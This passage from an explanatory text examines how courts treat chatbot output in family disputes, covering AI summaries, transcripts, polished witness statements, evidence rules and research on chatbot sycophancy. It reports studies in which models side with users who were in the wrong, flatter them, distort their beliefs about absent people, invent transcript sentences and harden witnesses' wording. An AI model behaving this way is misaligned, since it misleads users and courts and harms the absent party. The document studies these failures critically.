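In New York, Ben could cite *Weber* and demand a *Frye* hearing. Ana would then have to show that psychologists generally accept asking a chatbot to diagnose a relationship from one partner's messages, and she probably couldn't. But *Weber* comes from a trial-level court that handles estates, so a family judge doesn't have to follow it. It also places the duty to disclose on "counsel", so it is unclear whether the duty applies to a parent who represents herself.

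That ruling's broad definition of AI could also cause problems. It includes any "computational mechanism to simulate human intelligence" and expressly covers document generation and legal research. The duty to disclose applies to evidence that AI generated, so a lawyer who only used AI to find a case would not have to disclose it. But a bookkeeper who asked an assistant to add up school fees might have to, even though anyone could check the addition in five minutes.

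Other states are focusing more on what lawyers and litigants write than on what they offer as proof. In *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*, Couloumbis (2026) reports that a committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court wants to keep inaccurate or fabricated information out of court filings. Such a rule could matter if Ana's lawyer pasted Line C into a petition as though it were a finding, but it wouldn't settle whether Line C is evidence of anything. An Ontario committee is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence itself, and Wilbur reported that the text was due in November 2026.

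Many personal disputes never reach a court that applies the rules of evidence strictly. Small claims courts often relax them, as do some protective order hearings. Even in an ordinary custody trial, a judge may rely on material that nobody objected to. Line C could easily reach the judge in any of these settings, and the four tests can also help her decide how much weight to give it. If she considers what information the chatbot had about Ben, she will usually find that she has more, because she has heard from him.

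### England's presumption about computers

English courts are more trusting of computer evidence. They have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 statute required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could admit its records, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999.

The presumption contributed to one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran local branches because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing from their tills. The software had faults, but the accused had to point to evidence of them while the Post Office and its supplier held the technical records. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in 2024. Many lawyers and computer scientists have called for an end to the presumption.

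Ben would face a similar difficulty if he had to prove that a chatbot was malfunctioning when it wrote Line C. But even if the presumption applied, it wouldn't help Ana much, because a chatbot is built to produce a plausible reply and can write something false while working exactly as its developer intended. At most, the presumption supports the claim that the chatbot generated Line C from what Ana typed.

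English courts are stricter about the use of AI to prepare expert evidence. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge told experts to be open about using AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure. This resembles the duty to disclose in *Weber*, except that it falls on the expert.

England also has a rule that fits Line C well, though only for criminal trials. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if the accuracy of a machine's statement of fact depends on information from a person, a court can't admit the statement as evidence of that fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. If a similar rule applied in Ana's case, she would have to prove that what she had told the chatbot about Ben was accurate before the judge could consider its conclusion,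 and with that proof she would hardly need Line C.

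## AI-made summaries, transcripts and witness statements

Ana might leave out Line C and offer the judge something that looks more neutral, such as a chatbot's summary of the messages Ben really sent her, its transcript of a recorded argument, or a statement about 3 March that it helped her write. Software can change the meaning in all three cases, yet a judge may read the result less sceptically than an opinion about coercive control, because each is supposed to report what somebody wrote, said or saw.

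### The 30 worst messages out of 2,000

Suppose Ana and Ben exchanged 2,000 text messages over two years, and Ben wrote about half of them. Ana uploads the whole history to a chatbot and asks for "the 30 worst messages from Ben, with dates". The chatbot returns a list in which each entry has a date, a quotation and a short heading such as "Threat to withhold the children". Ana checks the quotations against her phone, and all of them are accurate.

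The list can still mislead. Ana asked for Ben's 30 worst messages and would have got 30 whether he had sent three cruel ones or 900, so the list's length doesn't show how often he behaved badly. All 30 might come from the fortnight after he moved out. The list also leaves out Ana's own messages because she didn't ask for them, and Ben could produce an equally ugly list of hers in a minute.

The quotations have also lost their context. If Ana had just told Ben that she had flu and asked him to keep the children until Monday, his reply "You won't be seeing them this weekend, then" was harmless, but it looks like a threat when quoted alone. Cutting a message short can also mislead. If Ben wrote "I'll take the kids if you're stuck at work", quoting only "I'll take the kids" can make his offer of help look like a threat, even though he wrote those words.

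The headings are the chatbot's own conclusions, much like Line C. A judge who reads "Threat to withhold the children" before the quotation will probably find it harder to interpret the quotation any other way.

If Ana asks for a few paragraphs of prose instead of quotations, the wording can drift further. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that chatbots' summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to state a finding too broadly, for example by turning a past-tense result about the people studied into a present-tense claim about people in general. Companies have since replaced the models in that study, and a medical paper is very different from a family quarrel. Still, the same change would turn "Ben was late on 3 March" into "Ben is late for handovers", which is a much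 more serious claim in a custody case.

A summary can also omit messages because the model never received them. Two thousand short texts might come to 30,000 words, which current models can take in at once. But some products cut a long file into pieces, search for the pieces that seem relevant to the question, and give the model only those. A search for hostile messages would find "You're useless" but might miss the apology Ben sent an hour later. Ana can't tell from the finished list whether the model received the whole file.

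### When a summary counts as proof

American federal courts treat a summary either as evidence or as a way of explaining evidence. Rule 1006 covers the first kind. It lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of writings or recordings too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The underlying material must be admissible, but the party doesn't have to submit all of it. The party must let the other side examine or copy the originals at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order them brought to court.

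Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024, covers illustrative aids, such as a timeline a lawyer shows on screen while questioning a witness. The judge may allow one unless dangers such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweigh its help in understanding the evidence. The aid isn't evidence, and jurors normally can't take it with them when they deliberate. The party using it should still put it in the court record where practicable, so an appeal court can see what the judge saw.

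Ana's list is a poor fit for Rule 1006. Two thousand messages are probably voluminous enough, and Ben already has his own copies. Messages he wrote aren't hearsay when Ana offers them against him. But courts expect a summary under this rule to represent the underlying material fairly and without argument. A list of the 30 worst messages doesn't summarise the 2,000, and its headings are arguments for Ana's side.

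She can offer the 30 messages as ordinary exhibits, without relying on Rule 1006. Ben can then use Rule 106, the rule on completing a partial statement, to ask for the surrounding messages. The list could serve as an illustrative aid, preferably without the headings. Its value then depends entirely on the exhibits, and it makes little difference that a chatbot helped find them.

Rule 1006 would suit the answer to a different request well. Suppose Ana asks how many visits they arranged and how many Ben cancelled, and the chatbot answers that he cancelled 14 of 60, with the date of each. Because the total includes the visits he kept, the figure shows how often he cancelled. Ben can check it in an evening, and if Ana called off six of the 14, he can show the judge the messages.

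Someone also has to vouch for the summary, and judges usually expect that to be the person who prepared it or supervised the work. Ana could testify that she compared every entry with the messages. If she hasn't, she has no better basis than Ben for saying the summary is accurate. A summary that draws conclusions could also fall under proposed Rule 707 if that draft became law. State courts may have no equivalent of Rule 107, but their judges have long allowed lawyers to use charts and timelines.

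### Speech turned into text

Suppose Ana's phone records her argument with Ben and an app turns it into a transcript. The software divides the sound into short stretches and predicts the most likely words for each. A separate step groups the stretches by voice and labels them "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Many products then pass the transcript to a language model, which tidies it or writes a summary.

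A transcription system that predicts likely words can produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke, particularly during silence or muffled speech. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the audio clips. Roughly 38% of the inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence to an innocent remark. The tests used a 2023 version, so the rate for a current product could be much lower, but even a low rate matters in a long recording. Invented sentences are as grammatical as the rest, so a typical reader won't notice them without checking the audio.

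An error in the speaker labels can be worse. If two parents shout over each other into one phone, the software may attach "You'll never see them again" to the wrong voice. The judge would then believe that the wrong parent made the threat, even though every word of the transcript was right.

Listening to the recording can correct both errors. Rule 1002 generally requires a party to produce a recording in order to prove what it contains, and courts commonly treat a transcript as an aid for following it. Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the contents if the original is lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed the original in bad faith. An app that automatically deletes audio after a month could therefore help a transcript get admitted as the only surviving version. The judge would have to decide whether leaving automatic deletion on during a custody case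 was bad faith or carelessness. Ana could testify to what she heard Ben say, with or without a recording.

### Recordings made in secret

Ana may not have told Ben that she was recording. American federal law generally lets a person record a conversation she takes part in, unless she does it to commit a crime or another legal wrong. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, at least for private conversations. In California, a judge will usually exclude a secret recording of a confidential conversation, though the state makes exceptions that can help victims of domestic violence. Using AI to transcribe an unlawful recording doesn't make the recording lawful.

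If she hides a phone in her child's school bag to record the child's weekend with Ben, her position is much weaker because she isn't part of the conversation. Some courts let a parent consent on the child's behalf. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a federal appeals court accepted this where the parent has a good-faith and objectively reasonable belief that recording is necessary and in the child's best interests. Wanting a better transcript for the custody hearing wouldn't meet that test.

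In Australia, Legal Aid NSW's *Using AI in family law*, updated in June 2026, warns parents that they can't use AI to record or transcribe a court hearing or a mediation. It also lists the meetings they may not record, including those with a family consultant, who may advise the court about the children. A parent whose phone automatically takes notes of every meeting could break these rules without thinking about it.

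### Social workers' notes

An error in a social worker's notes can do more harm than one in Ana's transcript, because family courts use those notes to decide whether a child is safe at home. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied how social workers use AI transcription. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, the researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use such tools for social care.

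Social workers had good reasons to like the tools. The Institute's *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) argues that they could give social workers considerably more time for the people in their care. But the Institute found that existing approaches to ethics and evaluation were "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

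In one case the researchers identified, an AI-generated summary wrongly recorded that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. The interviews show that such errors get into real case files, but not how often, because the researchers relied on what staff had noticed, and staff are likely to miss fabrications that sound plausible.

In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE explains what could happen if an error like that reached a family court. Before a court can place a child in care, it must find that the child has suffered or is likely to suffer significant harm. A parent's suicidal thoughts might form part of that finding. If the parent says "I didn't say that" and the software deleted the audio after 30 days, the court has no authoritative record to check. Lefley also warns that a parent who did say it could falsely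 blame the software, knowing that no recording exists.

Social workers took notes by hand for decades without keeping any audio, and parents disputed those notes too. But a social worker who writes her own notes has chosen each sentence and can defend it in court. One who approves a page of generated text at the end of a long day may not remember whether the parent mentioned suicide, yet her signature makes the text's account seem more reliable than it is.

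Keeping the audio until the case is over would settle many of these disputes. But it would require storing hours of recordings of frightened families, and JUSTICE accepts that privacy and storage are constraints. Police and prosecutors in England have already stressed the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it in criminal cases. The argument for keeping it is at least as strong when a court may remove a child from her parents.

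### What polishing does to a statement

Ana may ask a chatbot to make her court statement clearer and more professional. She writes "He smelled of drink", and the chatbot changes it to "Ben was visibly intoxicated". The edit replaces what she smelled with a conclusion that Ben was drunk, and adds a claim that she saw it. If Ana signs the statement, Ben's lawyer will ask what she saw, and she may only be able to say that he smelled of drink.

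Small changes in degree or certainty are harder to catch. A chatbot can turn "He was late a few times" into "He was persistently late", or "I think it was March" into "In March". A witness's expressions of uncertainty help a judge decide how far to trust the memory, but a chatbot asked for clear prose will tend to remove them.

### The New South Wales rules

New South Wales has some of the strictest rules on using AI to prepare witness evidence. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts Practice Note SC Gen 23, which the state's Supreme Court has applied since 3 February 2025. Nobody may use generative AI to generate the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Every such document must include a disclosure that AI was not used in any of these ways.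 The practice note applies to lawyers and to people without lawyers.

It would still let Ana use software that only corrects her spelling, transcribes her dictation or translates her words. She could also use a chatbot to generate a chronology, summarise documents or do work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. But she would need the court's permission, given only in exceptional cases, to attach to her affidavit a document she had made with AI for that purpose. She could therefore use her 30-message list to prepare, but couldn't attach it as proof without permission. This resembles the American distinction between an aid and evidence, but the rule for evidence is much stricter.

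Transcription is exempt on the assumption that a transcript contains only what somebody said. The practice note limits the exemption to software that doesn't otherwise generate substantive content, but Lefley's account of tools that fill silences with likely text suggests that some transcription software does generate such content. A witness who dictates her statement into such a tool might honestly but wrongly declare that AI generated none of it.

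The Local Court of New South Wales, a smaller court, adopted the same practice note from 12 January 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It hears many applications for protection from domestic violence, often involving people without lawyers.

Most parenting disputes in the state go to a federal family court instead, and Legal Aid NSW's advice, written for that court, is more permissive. Parents may use AI to research the law and prepare documents, as long as the tool doesn't change, enhance or invent their evidence. An affidavit must be in the parent's own words and describe only what she saw, heard or witnessed. She must tell the judge about her use of AI if asked, and the court can require evidence of how she used it. A parent could reasonably read this as allowing a chatbot to suggest headings for her affidavit, but not to rewrite the paragraph about 3 March.

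### References and apologies

Character references show why judges care who chose the words. In *DPP v Khan* (2024), a court in the Australian Capital Territory was sentencing Majad Khan for his part in a theft. LSJ's *ChatGPT infiltrates Australian courtroom* reports that he and two others arranged to buy $63,600 worth of e-cigarettes from a seller on Facebook Marketplace. Khan drove away with the goods, and an accomplice gave the seller envelopes of paper made to look like money.

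Justice David Mossop suspected that ChatGPT had generated one of Khan's references. He held that references apparently written with a chatbot's help should carry very little weight, according to Meridian Lawyers. He also thought lawyers should make appropriate enquiries and be able to tell the court whether AI had written or rewritten a reference.

The duty to ask is the stronger part of this ruling. A reference is useful because someone who knows the offender has decided what to say about him, and stock phrases suggest that nobody did. But judges can't reliably recognise AI prose, and a judge who tries may discount a sincere letter from a cousin who writes formally because English is his second language. Asking the cousin how he wrote the letter is fairer than guessing, and it lets him say what he knows in his own words.

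A New Zealand judge tried a more direct test in the case of Michae Win, who had pleaded guilty to arson and other offences. Her lawyer told the court in February 2026 that she had written letters of apology to the judge and the victims. LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Judge Tom Gilbert found them "nicely written" and asked a chatbot to draft a similar apology for comparison. This was a reasonable way to prompt questions, but a close match would be weak proof that a chatbot wrote the letters. People copied apologies from templates long before chatbots, and a model trained on many such letters will write something typical. If Ben sent the family judge a graceful apology for missing visits, his record of turning up since would be better evidence of regret.

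### A witness who rehearsed with a chatbot

A chatbot can go from summarising a witness's account to preparing the witness's answers, as the English Court of Appeal case *R v FGD* (2026) shows. The complainant was the only prosecution witness in a rape trial. During the trial, a search of the complainant's phone found two documents containing a summary of the complainant's account of the night, followed by 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. According to the introduction, the summary would let the complainant "see how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant described putting material into AI to prepare for court.

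English law forbids coaching witnesses on their evidence, whoever does it. In one case, a chatbot had suggested answers to a complainant, and the trial judge stopped the case after deciding that a fair trial had become impossible. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a new trial. The complainant had given their main account in a recorded police interview, apparently years before the trial and long before using AI. The jury could compare that account with the chatbot's text and decide how far the suggested answers had influenced the cross-examination.

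The court also thought AI coaching had an advantage over human coaching, which happens in private, because everything the AI had provided was in writing and could go to the jury. That covers only the AI's output, and the judges said they didn't know what prompts the complainant had typed. The significance of a suggested answer depends on whether the complainant or the chatbot first supplied the facts in it, which the full log would have shown but the two saved documents could not.

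Ana's case would raise the same question in a milder form. American lawyers may rehearse testimony with a witness as long as they don't encourage her to lie, so practising with a chatbot wouldn't by itself shock an American judge. But Ben's lawyer could still compare Line A, which Ana typed in March, with the polished account she gave at the hearing. If the smell of drink had become visible intoxication in her account, the lawyer would ask when it changed. The chatbot may also have affected Ana's memory, which is a separate problem because she might sincerely believe the stronger version.

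### The English proposals for civil cases

English civil courts already require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* proposed enforcing this by having lawyers who prepare a statement for trial declare that AI hadn't generated its content, including by rephrasing the witness's evidence. Spelling correction and transcription would need no declaration. The paper acknowledged that unless lawyers have to keep notes or audio of the interview, a statement prepared with AI could still mislead.

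People who answered the consultation disagreed about whether witness statements needed more safeguards. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) describes a common worry that AI could reshape or embellish evidence without anyone immediately noticing. The council's working group replied that the concern was partly old, and that it had to consider whether cross-examination and the witness's signed statement of truth were enough. Cross-examination works well when AI has added a phrase like "visibly intoxicated", because Ana can't describe what she didn't see. It works less well when AI has removed an "I think", because she may no longer remember having doubted the date.

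The final report, published in October, kept the idea but changed the wording. Witnesses themselves would declare that they hadn't used an AI tool that "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the working group's explanation that the rule concerns the result, not the tool. Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) notes that the declaration wouldn't ban any particular product and that parties wouldn't need permission to use AI.

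A declaration that uses the word "influenced" is difficult to sign. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research might count. Ana has discussed Ben with a chatbot for four months. Even if she closed the app and wrote her statement by hand, it is unclear whether she could honestly declare that those conversations had no influence on it. The narrower February wording was easier to sign truthfully, because a witness normally knows whether a chatbot rewrote her sentences. The October wording is closer to the real danger, but careful witnesses may be afraid to sign it, and careless ones will sign without thinking. A short list of examples of what counts as influence would help both.

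The proposals wouldn't directly govern a case like Ana's in England, because family proceedings have separate rules. They also leave open what to do about people without lawyers, whom the working group's terms of reference excluded. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group wants guidance for them urgently.

### People who have no lawyer

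The main argument against strict rules is that a chatbot may be the only drafting help a person can get. Official guidance for English judges, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, says that chatbots may be some litigants' only source of advice. A parent who struggles to write or is frightened of the other side may leave out facts the judge needs. A chatbot that asks what happened next and puts the answers in order could help her a great deal.

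A ban on rephrasing also disadvantages people without lawyers. If Ben has a solicitor, the solicitor will usually draft his statement, and it will be fluent and well organised. Ana may have to file her own first attempt. Lawyers' drafts can distort evidence too, which is why the English business courts have detailed rules about how lawyers prepare statements. But a solicitor has professional duties to the court and can lose the right to practise for breaking them, whereas a chatbot faces no penalty for changing Ana's "late" to "persistently late".

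AI drafting also has drawbacks. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, has suggested a strict page limit to help judges who are struggling with AI-drafted claims. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a report warning that litigants' AI tools could undermine efforts to reduce conflict in family cases. A forty-page statement listing every grievance since the wedding gives the judge more to read and Ben more to answer, and it may not help the children.

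We don't yet know whether people without lawyers do better with a chatbot. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review which found that the justice system measures AI's efficiency but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. Without that evidence, a complete ban on drafting help seems too strict for someone like Ana. A better rule would let her use a chatbot for spelling, translation and the order of events, but not to add facts or make them sound more certain. She could keep her first draft so that the judge can compare the two versions if Ben objects.

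Even that rule would be hard to enforce, because people might ignore a requirement to declare their use of AI, as the Civil Justice Council recognised. But Ben may already have Ana's log. If it shows her pasting in "He smelled of drink" and getting back "Ben was visibly intoxicated", a declaration that AI changed nothing would hurt her credibility far more than her original wording would have.

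## How chatbots respond to one side of a story and what that does to memory

A chatbot can change Ana's account even if she never asks it to edit it. She has described Ben to one for four months, and it has replied every time. If most of those replies took her side, she may arrive in court more certain of her case than if she had kept a diary, and her memory of some evenings may have changed too. Researchers have measured fairly well how much chatbots agree with users, but they know much less about how that agreement affects memory.

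### Why a model tends to accept what it hears

The model's only information about Ben is what Ana has typed. Relying on the user's description is sensible for most requests. If she writes that her tap drips, a useful reply starts by accepting that it does. But someone describing a quarrel has a stake in it and chooses which facts to include. Suppose Ana had moved the handover forward by half an hour that afternoon and Ben hadn't seen her message. Line A would read the same, and the model would have no sign that anything was missing.

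A friend who hears only Ana's side is better placed than a chatbot to respond, because the friend may know Ben and may have to face him later. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a friend might weigh how her advice affects everyone involved, while a chatbot has no such ties. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds that people often flatter each other in front of bystanders, who may ridicule the flattery, whereas nobody overhears a chatbot. It also argues that a chatbot usually starts agreeing once the user has made her opinion clear. If so, "Ben was out of line again" invites more agreement than "Ben was forty minutes late". The paper is theoretical, so this is only a prediction.

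Chatbots also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user beyond what the facts support. One likely cause is how companies use feedback in training. A company collects pairs of replies to the same message and records which reply a rater preferred. It then trains a second model to predict those choices, and adjusts the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. If raters slightly prefer replies that take their side, the chatbot learns to side with the user.

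*ELEPHANT* looked for this preference in the data itself. In 1,445 pairs of replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from another dataset, the figures were 5% and 4%. Training applies the same preference many times, so these small gaps could produce a stronger tendency to validate users in the finished model, but the comparison doesn't show how much stronger.

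Embry's *Washington Post Analysis Shows We Are Talking Too Much* reports that the Post analysed some 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that ChatGPT began its replies with "yes" or "correct" more than ten times as often as with "no". Many of those users were presumably right, so to show that a model agrees too much, researchers need cases in which it shouldn't have agreed.

### How often models take the user's side

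In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gathered such cases and tested 11 models on them. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven that anyone can download. The tests ran from March to August 2025.

The researchers used three collections of text. The first held 3,027 ordinary requests for personal advice. The second held 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers took only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The third held 6,560 sentences in which someone mentioned doing something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

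Their main measure is the action endorsement rate. GPT-4o read each reply to the advice requests and the harmful sentences, and labelled it as explicitly endorsing what the user had done, explicitly not endorsing it, or neither. The rate is then

endorsing replies ÷ (endorsing replies + non-endorsing replies).

If a model gave 1,000 replies, of which 300 endorsed the user, 200 didn't and 500 did neither, its rate would be 60%, although it endorsed the user in only 30% of its replies. The researchers left out the "neither" group because human checkers couldn't reliably confirm the finer labels within it. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests took an explicit position and counted toward the rate. The rate therefore shows how models lean when they take a side, but not how often they take one.

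For comparison, the researchers scored human answers to the same advice requests, some from Reddit and some from professional columnists. These answers endorsed the person asking 39% of the time. The models' rate was "48% higher" on average, which the accompanying chart shows as a difference from the 39% baseline, so the models seem to have endorsed the user about 87% of the time. The headline finding, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans, could also mean either percent or percentage points.

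The Reddit posts provide a cleaner test. The models could answer only with the forum's abbreviation for guilty or not guilty, so the researchers didn't have to exclude vague replies. On average, the models judged the poster not guilty in 51% of the posts. The human figure is zero only because the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged guilty. For the harmful sentences, the average endorsement rate was 47%.

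The Reddit result also shows that hearing only one side can't be the whole explanation. The forum's readers had only the same self-serving account as the models, yet they judged its author to be at fault, presumably because people telling their own story often reveal what they did wrong. Reddit's users have their own norms, and their verdicts don't establish who was actually at fault, but the result held when the researchers compared the models with paid crowdworkers instead.

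These figures limit how much a chatbot's support can prove. Suppose a model supported every user who was in the right and 51% of those who were in the wrong. Its support would be about 1.96 times (1 ÷ 0.51) as likely for a user in the right as for one in the wrong. After reading it, a judge who began with even odds could put the chance that the user was in the right at about two in three, or lower if the model sometimes failed to support users who were in the right. This calculation treats Reddit's verdicts as correct and concerns blame in everyday quarrels. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for coercive control, so it can't be applied directly to Line C, but support that a model gives to half the users who are in the wrong is weak evidence in any dispute.

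### What agreement did to people with a real conflict

Cheng and Lee's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the one closest to Ana's situation, 800 people each talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own life. The team asked for conflicts resembling one of four types, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and kept the stakes fairly low to avoid distressing anyone.

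Each participant exchanged eight rounds of messages with a version of GPT-4o. Half the participants, chosen at random, got a version with hidden instructions to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The other half got one instructed to treat their actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The agreeable version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did without these instructions.

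Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point, or 25%, higher. They also scored 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship, a measure that combined three questions about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing their own behaviour.

Participants also liked the agreeable chatbot more. Their trust in its competence was 8% higher and their trust in its integrity 9% higher, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair", though it had been instructed in advance to side with them.

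The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit and read a single reply. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis of such messages, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, against 50% after an agreeable one. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like didn't change its effect on these judgments, and neither did telling people that a human had written it. So Ana's lawyer probably can't undo the effect of four months of agreement by reminding her that she was only talking to a chatbot.

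The main weakness of all three experiments is that they had no neutral condition. They compared a chatbot that approved of everything with one that disapproved of everything. The critical chatbot may have caused some of the one-point difference by making people doubt themselves, a few of them perhaps too much. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. That is a fair reason for leaving them out, but the results therefore can't show how much surer a person becomes after talking to an agreeable chatbot than after talking to nobody.

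Minutes after the conversation, the team also measured what participants intended to do, but not what they did the following week. Nobody independently judged who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, so for any participant who was blameless, feeling more in the right was an improvement.

People may also find agreement harder to notice than flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read and rate conversations with chatbots. They found that sycophancy has three separable parts: eagerness to please, excitement and uncritical agreement. Raters tended to think worse of chatbots they saw as eager to please and better of those they saw as excited, but uncritical agreement had no clear link to their impressions. Raters also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, so a user who wants sympathy could easily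 mistake agreement for understanding.

### The same quarrel from both sides

A model might clear someone whom Reddit users blamed because it has more lenient standards. *ELEPHANT* tests for this by describing a quarrel to the same model twice, once from each side. A lenient but consistent model could still blame the same person both times, while a sycophantic one would clear whoever was telling the story.

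A model that takes the speaker's side often enough must contradict itself. Suppose it hears each of 100 conflicts twice, once from each person, and backs the speaker in 80 conflicts each time. It fails to back the first person in 20 conflicts and the second person in 20. Even if those are 40 different conflicts, it backed both people in the other 60. In general, a model that backs one side in *a*% of conflicts and the other in *b*% must back both in at least (*a* + *b* − 100)% of them. If it backs each side 51% of the time, that minimum is only 2%, so a rate near one half is almost no guide to consistency unless someone asks the model about both sides of the same conflicts.

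The researchers took 1,591 Reddit posts about quarrels in which the forum had decided that the poster wasn't in the wrong. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the point of view of the person who was in the wrong, then asked the same 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models' verdicts cleared both people in 48% of the pairs.

The models varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared both people in 15% of pairs, GPT-5 in 22% and GPT-4o in 40%. Several downloadable models did so in more than 60%. When the models could write freely instead of giving a verdict, they accepted both people's framing of the quarrel in 76% of pairs on average. A model that avoids clearing both people may therefore still treat each one's description of events as correct.

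Two "not guilty" verdicts don't always contradict each other, since two people can quarrel without either being much to blame. GPT-4o produced the rewritten versions, and it may have made the wrongdoer sound more reasonable than the real person would have. A model given two stories with different facts may be responding sensibly to each. But Ana's and Ben's stories would differ in the same way, so the verdict would still depend on which of them was typing.

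*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) extended the test to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and found that it sided with both people less often. This suggests that reasoning helps but doesn't establish it, because the study was a five-week student project on one such model.

### Newer models and the apps people use

Most of the models in those studies are now old. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, November 2026) repeated parts of *ELEPHANT* with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and collected 57,000 replies.

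They also corrected a weakness in the earlier research. Researchers usually reach a model through its API, a connection for programmers, whereas Ana uses a website or app in which the company may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters sent the same text both ways. They counted how often each model validated the user, softened its criticism, accepted the user's framing, or cleared both people in a quarrel. Pooling the four measures gives these rates:

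| Model | In the consumer app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These pooled rates may overstate the models' faults, because softening a criticism or acknowledging someone's feelings is often just polite. The two-sided test is more informative. The share of pairs in which ChatGPT cleared both people was 24 percentage points higher in its app than through the API. DeepSeek cleared both in 82.3% of pairs through the API but 43% in its app. Klem and Peters couldn't see what the companies had added to their apps, so they couldn't explain either difference.

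The problem has therefore persisted beyond the models researchers first tested, but the older numbers are a poor guide to any product on sale. They came mostly from APIs, and a model's rate can change greatly between versions. DeepSeek-V3 cleared both people in 65% of pairs in *ELEPHANT*. Its successor did worse through the API and better in the app. All four companies have released newer models since, and a lawyer who wants to know how Ana's chatbot behaved would have to test the version she used in the same app.

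Klem and Peters also sent each text to the apps three times. On the two-sided test, a quarrel had the same outcome all three times in 91.4% of cases. So a user who keeps requesting new replies will usually get the same verdict, at least when the verdict is a single word. The judged features of longer replies, such as whether the model accepted the user's framing, were less stable.

Ana's conversation has gone on for four months, an important difference from this study and the older ones, in which each test was a fresh conversation containing one story.

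### Real conversations about absent people

Anthropic can observe longer conversations because they happen on its own service. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, leave their moral judgments to the chatbot, or act against their own values.

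Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any subject, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

The study's findings resemble Line C. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. Claude usually did this by validating what the user already believed, and less often by offering its own diagnosis, such as "he is clearly a narcissist". In some conversations it labelled people "toxic" or "abusive" and told users what to do about the relationship. Some users sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, including one who said "it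 wasn't me".

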